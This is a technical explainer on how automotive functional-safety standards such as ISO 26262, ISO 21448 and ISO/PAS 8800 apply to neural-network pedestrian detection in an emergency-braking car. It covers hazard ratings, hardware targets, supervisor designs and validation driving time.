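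ISO/PAS 8800 also covers causes that fall under the first two questions. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. A memory error that changes the network's stored values is an ordinary malfunction, but the engineers also need to know how the network behaves with the wrong values.

Even if the answer to the first question is "yes" because the car departed from its design, the next step should be to ask whether an attacker caused it. Replacing the car's software also makes it depart from its design, but evidence that chips rarely fail doesn't show that the car is safe from someone who can choose when it fails. The introduction to ISO 21448 refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks, so ISO/SAE 21434 covers a hazard caused by an attack, whatever the earlier answers were.

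Misuse can add a second cause to the same accident. When the network misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver would brake, but a driver who trusts the braking system too much and has stopped watching the road does not. ISO calls this indirect misuse, since the driver's inattention did not cause the network's error. Direct misuse triggers the dangerous behaviour itself, for example when a driver activates a motorway function in a city and the car runs a stop sign.

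Some hazards fall outside both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could injure someone's eyes even if it worked perfectly. ISO refers readers to the laser safety standard IEC 60825 for that hazard. The two standards also exclude fire and electric shock unless a malfunction or the intended function directly causes them.

### Eleven causes, sorted

| Cause | Hazard | Owning standard | Supporting standards |
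|---|---|---|---|
| A broken chip in the brake controller sends a braking command | Braking without need | ISO 26262 | None |
| A programming error makes the braking logic ignore a detection | Failing to brake | ISO 26262 | None |
| A memory error changes the network's stored values | Either | ISO 26262 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Interference from a radio transmitter disturbs the camera's signal | Either | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448, ISO 11452-2 |
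| The specification starts braking too late for wet roads | Failing to brake in time | ISO 21448 | None |
| Low sun washes out the image and the network finds no pedestrian | Failing to brake | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The training set contains too few children, and the network misses one | Failing to brake | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker forges the camera's data | Either | ISO/SAE 21434 | None |
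| The driver relies on the system and stops watching the road | Failing to brake, with nobody to step in | ISO 21448 | ISO 26262 |
| A confusing display leads the driver to think the system is on when it is off | Failing to brake | ISO 21448 | European Statement of Principles on human-machine interface |
| A roadside transmitter reports an obstacle that isn't there, in a car that receives such messages | Braking without need | ISO 21448 | ISO 20077, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 |

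Most of these assignments follow an overview table in the introduction to ISO 21448, but the table doesn't rank the standards it lists for each cause. The split between owning and supporting standards comes from the five questions, and engineers could dispute some of the rows. For example, the table groups electromagnetic interference with weather, as an effect of the vehicle's surroundings, and lists ISO 21448 first. But a camera signal corrupted by interference is no longer the signal the designers specified, so ISO 26262 is the more natural owner. Test standards such as ISO 11452-2 help show that the electronics can withstand the interference.

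The rows on low sun and training data can also be hard to tell apart, because a network may fail in low sun because its training set contained few such images. The recorded image can help identify the cause. If the sun has turned the relevant pixels completely white, retraining cannot recover the lost information. The remedy is a better camera, a second sensor or a restriction on when the system operates, and these decisions belong in the ISO 21448 analysis. If a person can still make out the pedestrian in the image, the weakness probably lies in what the network has learned, and the ISO/PAS 8800 work on data becomes the main argument.

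### Sensor faults that fit two standards

A recent classification of sensor faults provides a good test of the method, because it includes cases that are harder than a broken chip. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by root cause. They then matched the resulting five categories to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448:

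| Category | Example in a camera | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Glare, fog or raindrops on the lens | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | The camera no longer points exactly where the software expects | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Software | The camera's built-in software drops images | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic (several causes acting together) | A cracked lens that lets in moisture | Between the two |

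They describe the match as indicative. They also use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does, to include anything outside the sensor that spoils its output. They count fog as a fault, but ISO 26262 does not, because it defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make an element fail. A team that copied their list into its ISO 26262 analysis without noticing the difference would put fog under the wrong standard.

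The cracked lens is their clearest example of a cause that falls under both standards. A small crack lets in moisture, and the crack and condensation scatter light in complicated ways. The crack is a departure from the design. The condensation comes from the weather, and the network's difficulty with the resulting blur is a performance insufficiency. If the ISO 26262 team studies only dry cracks and the ISO 21448 team studies only condensation on intact lenses, both can finish without examining the combination. Possenti and colleagues warn that combined faults can look like ordinary variation in the scene, so a monitor designed to detect single faults may miss them.

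It makes sense to record which standard covers each link in the chain. ISO 26262 can cover whether the car detects the crack, and ISO 21448 can cover how well the network performs on blurred images. Somebody also has to test the two together. Possenti and colleagues have published software that helps with this, with 41 routines for adding faults to camera images, including a broken lens with condensation. They did not calibrate the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so the results can show whether the network is sensitive to such damage but not how often the car would fail to detect a pedestrian.

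Miscalibration from ageing can fall under either standard, depending on what the design specifies. Suppose the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road and the software judges distance by how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear. At 50 metres, they appear about 1.5 degrees below it. If years of vibration have tilted the camera by half a degree, the software will place the pedestrian at about 37 or 75 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. If the design allows a tilt of at most 0.2 degrees, the camera has departed from its design, and ISO 26262 applies. If the design allows a full degree, the camera is still within its limits but the specification is bad, and ISO 21448 applies. ISO 21448 also applies if the design sets no limit, because the specification is then incomplete.

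Sorting hazards by whole category can also assign them to the wrong standard. Possenti and colleagues count water in the sensor housing as an environmental fault, and they assign environmental faults to ISO 21448. But the water can short-circuit the electronics and stop the sensor completely, which is a malfunction and would fall under ISO 26262 by the first question. Their categories are useful for finding causes, but each entry still needs to be sorted separately.

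The classification explicitly excludes errors that AI software makes when it interprets sensor data. A team that used it as a complete list of causes would have nowhere to record the absence of children from the training set.

### Components that need no ASIL

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sets the strictness of development by an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers derive the ASIL from the severity of the possible harm, the driver's exposure to situations where it could occur, and controllability. The lowest combinations receive the label QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL and means that the company's normal quality processes are enough.

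Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that components rated QM can still be relevant to safety, especially AI components. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, it can mistakenly place the car on the motorway and offer the function. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

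Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed this error twice. Under ISO 26262, they rated it S2 for severity (severe injuries that people probably survive), E2 for exposure (low probability) and C2 for controllability (most drivers can normally cope), which together give QM. Under ISO 21448, they again rated it S2 and C2, but the initial rating does not include exposure. Because both values were above zero, they concluded that the standard required them to assess the remaining risk.

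The low exposure produced the QM label. With the same severity and controllability, medium exposure would have given ASIL A and high exposure ASIL B. Counting exposure makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the fault and the rare situation have to coincide by chance. With a functional insufficiency, the situation can trigger the error, so every car with the same software may make the same mistake each time it passes the same stretch of road. The rarity of such roads still affects the total risk, but it doesn't justify skipping the analysis.

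Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk in their example is too high and don't measure it, so the example shows that a QM component can need further analysis, not that this one is dangerous. Their conclusion that every AI perception component needs a full ISO 21448 assessment is also too broad. The standard covers functions for which awareness of the surroundings is essential to safety, so it would not cover a camera that only recognises the driver's face to adjust the seat.

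They are also inconsistent about whether ISO 21448 requires the further assessment when either severity or controllability is above zero, or only when both are. The difference could matter a lot for emergency braking. A carmaker might argue that a failure to brake is C0, controllable in general, because the driver is watching the road and most cars lacked emergency braking for decades. Under ISO 26262, a hazard rated C0 needs no ASIL. If ISO 21448 requires both values to be above zero, the same rating would end the analysis under that standard too, and nobody would have to examine how the system performs in low sun or around children.

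ISO requires engineers to consider hazards that arise when functional insufficiencies combine with foreseeable indirect misuse, which includes drivers coming to rely on the system. A driver who has stopped watching the road can't easily save the pedestrian, so a controllability rating of C0 is hard to defend.

Sorting hazards too early hides risks like these. For example, the functional safety team might rate the components first, remove everything with a QM label from the list and hand the rest to the ISO 21448 team. The second team then never sees the network's failure to detect pedestrians, even though its standard is meant to address that failure. The risk disappears without anyone deciding that it is acceptable, because the company treated a rating for malfunctions as a rating for all risks.

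The remedy is to start from one list of hazards for the whole vehicle and sort them by cause rather than by component. STPA, a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, can help build that list. It examines the controllers, sensors, people and surroundings together, and Abbaspour and colleagues note that it finds both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. The QM label then goes next to the malfunction it applies to. For a missed pedestrian, the list might show "QM" beside a dead camera and "remaining risk not yet assessed" beside low sun.

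## Argue that malfunctions are controlled: IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and their extensions to AI

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in cars, and IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it covers them in many other industries. To argue that malfunctions are controlled, a company shows that dangerous random hardware failures are rare or that the system catches them in time. It also shows that it specified, designed and programmed the system rigorously enough to keep out serious human mistakes.

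Random hardware failures and systematic failures need different evidence. Engineers can estimate the probability of a random hardware failure from records of how often similar parts break. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and IEC 61508 defines it as a failure that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate. ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats this definition. For example, if a programming error stops the braking logic from responding to pedestrians beside parked vans, every car with that software will fail to brake for them every time.

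A second brake controller helps when a chip in the first one breaks, but if both run the same code, a fault in that code affects both at once. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, describe the usual remedy, which is to use different circuits, software or developers for the two controllers, or channels. They add that an AI channel could provide some of this diversity, although traditional functional safety rules do not permit one.

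The standards therefore set numerical limits for random faults and prescribe methods for avoiding systematic errors, as *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains. The integrity level, called SIL (1 to 4) in IEC 61508 and ASIL in ISO 26262, determines how strict the limits and methods must be.

### An ASIL for unneeded braking

ISO 26262 calls its procedure for finding the ASIL hazard analysis and risk assessment. It runs as follows:

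1. Describe the dangerous behaviour, here full braking with nothing ahead.
2. List driving situations in which it could hurt someone.
3. Rate each situation for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).
4. Look up the ASIL for each combination.
5. Write a safety goal that rules out the behaviour, and give it the highest ASIL found.

The ratings have these approximate meanings. The percentages are guidance, not hard limits.

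| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never occurs | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% can avoid it |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
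| 4 | (not used) | More than 10% of driving time | (not used) |

The standard lists the ASILs in a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. If any rating is 0, the situation needs no ASIL. Otherwise, a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM.

Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h with another car one second (about 33 metres) behind it. A hardware fault makes the network's computer command full braking. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. Because both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap would have to be at least 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. The car behind therefore hits the one in front at a speed difference of almost 50 km/h. A motorcyclist following at that distance could easily die, and other traffic may run into the wreck.

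| Situation | S | E | C | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway at 120 km/h, vehicle one second behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Steep descent, heavy lorry close behind | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Slow town traffic at 30 km/h, car close behind | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Straight, empty road | 0 | – | – | – | None |

A real analysis would have far more rows, but these four give the safety goal "the car shall not brake at full force without need" a rating of ASIL C.

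Every rating in the table is a judgement, and another team could reach a different ASIL. If drivers follow that closely for more than 10% of driving time, exposure rises to 4 and the motorway row becomes ASIL D. If the team instead expects the victims to survive, the row drops to ASIL B. A team could also lower the exposure rating by splitting "motorway" into dozens of narrow, rare situations, but ISO 26262 requires companies to avoid a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL.

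*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that assistance systems normally need no integrity level if a human can always override them. The rule does not work for the braking car, because its driver could press the accelerator but probably not soon enough, and the person who most needs to react is in another vehicle.

### What the hardware targets measure

Requirements derived from a safety goal inherit its ASIL. For hardware, Part 5 of ISO 26262 translates the ASIL into numerical targets.

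| ASIL | Target failure rate per hour | Largest share of the failure rate from uncaught single faults | Events a year in a million cars at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 4 |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3% | 40 |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | 10% (recommended) | 40 |
| A | None | None | – |

The last column assumes that each car drives 400 hours a year. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which compares integrity levels across industries, gives the same approximate rates for ASIL B, C and D and adds 10⁻⁶ for ASIL A. The ASIL A rate is useful for comparison, but Part 5 does not require it.

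The failure rate in the second column is the average probability per hour, over the vehicle's life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal. Engineers calculate it by adding up the components' failure rates and allowing for the faults that self-tests and other safety mechanisms catch. They could hardly measure it on the road, because showing with 95% confidence that unneeded braking happens less than once in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours of driving without a single case.

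The target covers only random hardware failures. A carmaker can meet it by a wide margin and still sell a car that brakes for shadows, because the calculation leaves out programming errors and the neural network's mistakes.

For software, the ASIL mostly affects which methods ISO 26262 recommends. Part 6 lists each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral at each level. In the first edition, for example, graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions after an error) was recommended at ASIL B and highly recommended at ASIL C. These ratings are not based on failure rates. Safety engineers rely instead on long experience that software developed this way rarely fails dangerously.

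### Where a neural network breaks the argument

Part 6 of ISO 26262 assumes that engineers write down what a component must do, refine the description step by step into code, and check each step against the one before. With a neural network, they can complete only the early steps. They can require the network to detect pedestrians and specify what images they need, but they can't write rules that cover every pedestrian. A training set replaces the detailed specification, and it is always incomplete.

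Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest using partial specifications where rules exist, such as the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. In the braking system, this rule could stop the car from braking for a lamp post mistaken for a pedestrian, but it would not help the network find a child it had missed.

Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have executed, also loses most of its value for a neural network. In the hand-written braking logic, a branch that no test has reached may contain an error. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of it. A good network differs from a useless one in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and code coverage doesn't measure those. Inspection doesn't solve the problem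 either, because a reviewer could read a million weights without finding out whether the network recognises a child in a raincoat. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) names inspection and structural coverage as two practices in Part 6 that need special treatment for neural networks.

A wrong output also isn't necessarily a fault. If the specification allows the network to miss one pedestrian in 50, a single miss doesn't depart from the design. The miss does resemble a systematic failure, because the same image will normally produce it again and only a design change, such as retraining, will remove it. But a reviewer has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may fix the error on that image and cause errors on others, and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that developers can't analyse the effects of retraining in fine detail. With ordinary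 code, they can often trace which functions a changed line affects.

Salay and colleagues examined how many of the 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262 Part 6 still apply to machine learning. Of the 34 that concern individual software units, about 40% made no sense for an ML component, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others, such as fault injection, still apply. Testers can cut a network's connections or change its weights at random, which is a sensible way to study the memory errors that ISO 26262 still covers. However, the share of techniques that still apply doesn't reliably show how much of the safety argument holds, because some techniques matter more than others. The highly recommended techniques that applied directly were concentrated at the lower ASILs.

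Salay and Czarnecki then restated each Part 6 requirement for ML in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adding requirements where the standard had no counterpart. Later documents have taken up several of the gaps from the 2017 analysis:

- Drivers who trust the automation too much can create hazards without any malfunction, which ISO 21448 now covers.
- Training data needed requirements of its own. Besides its clause on data, ISO/PAS 8800 has one that adapts ISO 26262 to AI systems, as the contents list from ISO (2024) shows.
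- Many techniques assumed hand-written code. An annex of TR 5469 goes through the software part of IEC 61508 and assesses how it applies to AI.

The 2017 paper also recommended that ISO 26262 allow ML only inside individual components, not for the whole path from sensor to steering wheel, because an end-to-end network has no stable internal parts to specify and test separately. Research on end-to-end driving networks has continued, and Ullrich and colleagues describe them as one of the current architectures. The example car meets the 2017 recommendation because its braking logic is separate from its network.

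### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Engineers often hear that IEC 61508 advises against using AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads a row in Table A.2 of the software part, IEC 61508-3, as doing so at SIL 2 and above. The paper lists properties that AI may compromise, including predictability, simplicity and a design that engineers can verify. Klüver and colleagues report a similar interpretation that extends even to diagnostics.

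*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* reads the row more narrowly, as covering only AI used for fault correction, such as software that reconfigures itself after an error. This reading fits better because the row's title is about fault correction. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after justifying it and agreeing the reasons with the assessor. But even read narrowly, the row doesn't provide a method for showing that a pedestrian detector is safe, so the practical obstacle remains.

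ISO 26262 contains no such row. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* calls it the only safety standard its authors knew of that allows AI, because the standard doesn't mention AI. That reading is generous, since a neural network in an ASIL C function still has to satisfy Part 6.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 provides a way to decide how far the existing standards apply to a use of AI. It classifies each use along two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes how the AI can affect a safety function, which keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. The examples below apply the levels to a car.

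| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps to write the braking logic |
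| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that sorts test reports |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A sign reader that gets drivers to slow down, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | A voice assistant on an isolated computer |

The other axis is the technology class. AI belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that meet the remaining needs. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when ISO/IEC published the report in January 2024.

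At usage level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At every other level, learning must stop before the product goes into service, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route.

The pedestrian detector is at level A1. Parts of one component can fall into different classes, so the C++ libraries that run the network can be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. To justify Class II, the carmaker has to name the properties the network needs, such as robustness to changes in lighting, and the methods that show it has them. TR 5469 lists many candidate methods but sets no acceptance threshold for any of them.

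In KAN's article on the draft, Steimers and Bömer criticised this scheme because the usage level ignores how dangerous the whole system is. A wrong decision at level A1 could cause a minor injury or kill several people. They also objected that the class depends only on compliance with functional safety standards, and not on features of the technology itself, even though the report exists because those standards fail to address AI. They thought the report's clause on the properties of AI, such as complexity and transparency, would be a better basis. The published version kept the classes, so engineers should use them alongside the ASIL, never in place of it.

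The border between levels C and D is easy to get wrong, as a recent design for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) trained one set of models to estimate the size of a leak and another to forecast how the gas will spread. Operators can use the forecast to act early. An independent, conventional shutdown system closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because it can't interfere with the shutdown.

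Level C looks like a better fit than level D for the forecasting models. The developers built them to help operators avoid shutdowns, and TR 5469's examples of level C include a change in how often a safety system has to act. A forecast that wrongly reassures the operators could lead to more shutdowns, and the safety case would then depend more on the shutdown system working every time. The choice matters because level D would let the developers retrain the models during operation and skip the additional requirements for Class II.

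### A conventional function that supervises the network

Developers can use conventional, well-understood software to protect against the failures of a neural network that nobody can fully verify. TR 5469 includes this approach in its scope, and Flehmig and colleagues summarise its suggested architectures: a non-AI backup that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within fixed limits, and several ML components whose outputs the system compares or combines. Klüver and colleagues describe a related arrangement under IEC 61508, in which a conventional monitor takes on the AI component's safety requirements.

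For the braking car, the supervisor could be a small hand-written program that ends any automatic full braking after half a second when the car is travelling above 80 km/h. Unneeded braking would then slow the car by about 16 km/h. A driver 33 metres behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds would lose less than six metres of the gap before reacting, which leaves plenty of room to slow down. If tests show that at least 99% of drivers cope, controllability in the motorway row improves from C3 to C1, and the remaining hazard drops from ASIL C to ASIL A.

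The limiter has to meet ASIL C because the car now depends on it, and it must be independent of the network so that one fault can't disable both. That is achievable because the program is short and Part 6 was written for code like it. At lower speeds, where the limiter stays off, the other rows keep their ratings.

The limiter allows only half a second of braking even for a real pedestrian on the motorway. It also doesn't help at any speed when the network misses a pedestrian, because a supervisor can block a command from the network but can't detect someone the network missed. Detecting those pedestrians would take a second method, such as another sensor with its own software, that works in the conditions where the network fails.

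### TS 22440 and the next editions

The TS 22440 series is meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. The requirements in Part 1 concern properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and it gives specific details on machine learning. BSI also says that Part 3 contains examples and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

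Work on TS 22440 has been slow. ISO/IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project on 6 May 2024, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October 2026, six months after comments on Part 3 closed. National bodies request changes at that stage, so a company can use the drafts to prepare but shouldn't write their clause numbers into a contract.

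Part 1 only supplements the existing functional safety standards, so much depends on their next editions. Forecasts for IEC 61508 conflict. In 2022, Steimers and Bömer reported that the revision made no provision for AI. Two years later, Klüver and colleagues, who included staff of the testing company TÜV Nord, wrote that the next edition would change its position on AI, or at least give hints on how to establish rules for assessing it. The later forecast is more likely to be right, because interest in AI had grown and TR 5469 had been published by then. If the next edition gives only hints, the detailed requirements would still have to come from TS 22440.

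The road-vehicle committee has so far put its AI material in ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document that adapts ISO 26262, and this is the best clue to how ISO 26262 will handle AI in future. The committee must convert or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800 by the end of 2030, and it could move some of the content into ISO 26262 then. A carmaker starting a project now should plan on using the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 together with ISO/PAS 8800.

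### Should AI have its own integrity levels?

Integrity levels are convenient because a carmaker that buys an "ASIL C" controller from a supplier knows roughly what it is getting. Several researchers have tried to extend these levels to AI.

Klüver and colleagues describe one proposal, called AI-SIL. Engineers first split the function into conventional and AI parts. For the AI part, they assess how complex its inputs are (entropy) and how complex its outputs are (non-determinism). They combine both with the ordinary SIL to get a "level of rigour" for development. A network that reads three temperature sensors would need less rigour than one that reads camera images. Klüver's team also built its own model, in which developers enter how well they meet a list of requirements and a small neural network estimates the achievable SIL. The estimate depends on the judgement of experts, who used literature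 and their own experience to choose the degree of fulfilment that each SIL requires.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach can hardly work for learned functions. At a given SIL, new methods for AI should be as effective as the old methods are for ordinary software, but the standards never state how effective the old methods are. The failure probabilities attached to each SIL apply to random hardware faults, and the standards treat all software faults as systematic. So nobody can check whether a new table of AI methods is as effective as the old one.

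They also doubt that AI could meet numerical targets if the standards did apply them. A SIL 4 function that acts on demand is allowed to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas common classifiers err once in every 10 to 1,000 cases. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares typical accuracies of 80% to 99% with the tolerable rate for SIL 4 in railways, which is less than 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour and function.

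The numerical objection is weaker than it looks. SIL 4 is the hardest case, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would be within reach of the SIL 2 range. Accuracy per image is also a different measure from hazards per hour. If a car's network processes ten images a second and gets 99% of them right, it makes 360 errors an hour, but the car brakes unnecessarily only if false detections persist long enough to trigger the braking logic. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires knowing how errors cluster.

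The objection about effectiveness is harder to answer. Defenders of AI levels could correctly reply that nobody has quantified the value of a code review for conventional software either. But conventional methods have been used for decades, and the new tables would at first have to rely on the credibility those methods have gained.

Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases instead, in which the company argues explicitly why its chosen measures are enough for this product in this setting. Guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), likewise concludes that AI needs alternative safety arguments, because AI methods differ so much from those the standards recommend. Assurance cases take longer to assess than a table of methods, and assessors may disagree about the same case.

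The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an integrity level has two uses. It expresses how much the system must reduce the risk, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this works for AI as well. The hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so the braking hazard is equally serious whether a network or a hand-written program causes it. The integrity level is also used to select methods that are supposed to be sufficient, but nobody can yet justify that selection for a learned function. The carmaker can keep ASIL C for the safety goal and use it to decide how strict and how independent the review of the network must be. It should not label the network "ASIL C" based on a checklist, because the next engineer might conclude that somebody had shown how often the network is wrong.

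## Argue that the function is good enough when nothing is broken: ISO 21448

A neural network that works as designed can still fail to detect a child or make the car brake for a shadow. Under ISO 21448, the carmaker has to argue that the remaining risk from such functional insufficiencies is not unreasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, so the carmaker has to choose a numerical limit for the risk and justify it.

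ISO 21448 covers systems from level 1 driver assistance up to fully automated cars, including cars that someone operates or assists remotely. It excludes deliberate abuse of a function and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO also does not intend it for existing functions with well-established validation methods, such as airbags and stability control. The scope clause explicitly includes emergency intervention systems, so a carmaker can't exempt emergency braking on the grounds that it has been on sale for years. Validation methods that worked for a radar tracking metal objects also don't show that a neural network recognises people.

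Companies have a lot of freedom in how they follow ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) finds that the standard contains few "shall" sentences and that these are abstract. The clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy never require anyone to quantify a risk. Even so, the paper reports that a German regulation on autonomous driving accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A carmaker therefore learns little from a supplier's claim of compliance unless the supplier also discloses how much risk it accepted and how it tested for it.

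### From specification to field monitoring

The procedure takes up clauses 5 to 13. For the braking car, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Specify the function, its operating conditions and its known limits (clause 5). The network might have to find pedestrians up to 60 metres away, by day and under street lights.
2. Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which state how much risk may remain (clause 6).
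3. Look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun (clause 7).
4. If the risk is too high, modify the design (clause 8). The carmaker could add a sensor or restrict the function. It then goes back to step 1, because the change may cause new problems.
5. Plan the tests and set validation targets, the measurable results that would show that the car meets the acceptance criteria (clause 9).
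6. Test the known hazardous scenarios, on the sensors, planning software and brakes separately and on the whole car (clause 10).
7. Search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, for example by driving test cars on public roads (clause 11).
8. Review the evidence and decide whether to recommend release (clause 12).
9. Monitor the cars in use, and check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate (clause 13).

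Step 2 can end the analysis early. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, engineers may drop a behaviour if each hazard it causes is either controllable in general or harmless. The analysis therefore continues only if severity and controllability are both above zero for at least one hazard, which settles the point on which Abbaspour and colleagues were inconsistent. Putze and colleagues object that "controllable in general" still allows a low probability of harm, which can mean many injuries in a fleet of a million cars.

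Step 3 ends with a decision that has two conditions. The overall remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Suppose a car does better than its target on average but regularly fails to detect wheelchair users at dusk. Once the carmaker knows about this failure, the car doesn't meet the second condition, however good its average is.

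ISO lists several ways to justify an acceptance criterion. The new system could be at least as safe as a comparable one already in use, or it could prevent more harm than it causes. The carmaker could also reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, or show that the system adds very little to people's natural risk of dying. ISO's example for emergency braking limits unneeded braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is strict because most unneeded braking doesn't end in a collision, but also generous because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision.

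### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: low sun washes out the image and the car doesn't stop |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car copes with a scene that nobody considered | Area 3: the car brakes for a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, and nobody has thought of such vans |

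The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. When a test driver meets the van, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and when the developers fix the problem, it moves to area 1. The areas describe one version of one system, so retraining the network can move a scenario back without anyone noticing.

Language models can help with the search. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used one model to write test scenarios and a second to criticise them, then ran the scenarios in a simulator. Depending on the outcome, the first model wrote variations on a difficult scenario or tried something new. The method runs on a laptop and found more hazards than the baselines. It can shrink area 3, but it can't measure what is left, because the model picks scenarios for their difficulty rather than their frequency on real roads.

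### How much driving is enough?

Suppose the carmaker decides that unneeded braking may cause at most one collision in 10 million hours of driving. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The simplest test is to drive for long enough without a collision. Like ISO's example, it assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution, so they happen independently and at a constant average rate *r*. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). For 95% confidence, a car that only just reaches the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck:

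e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

With *r* at one in 10 million hours, *T* is about 30 million hours.

The carmaker can shorten the test by counting unneeded braking, which happens more often than the collisions it causes. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 25% of these events, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in 40% of those. One unneeded braking in ten then leads to a collision, so if the limit is one collision per ten million hours, the car may brake without need once per million hours.

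| Event that testers count | Limit | Driving time without one | Time for 100 cars driving 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision after unneeded braking | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 82 years |
| Unneeded braking | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 8.2 years |

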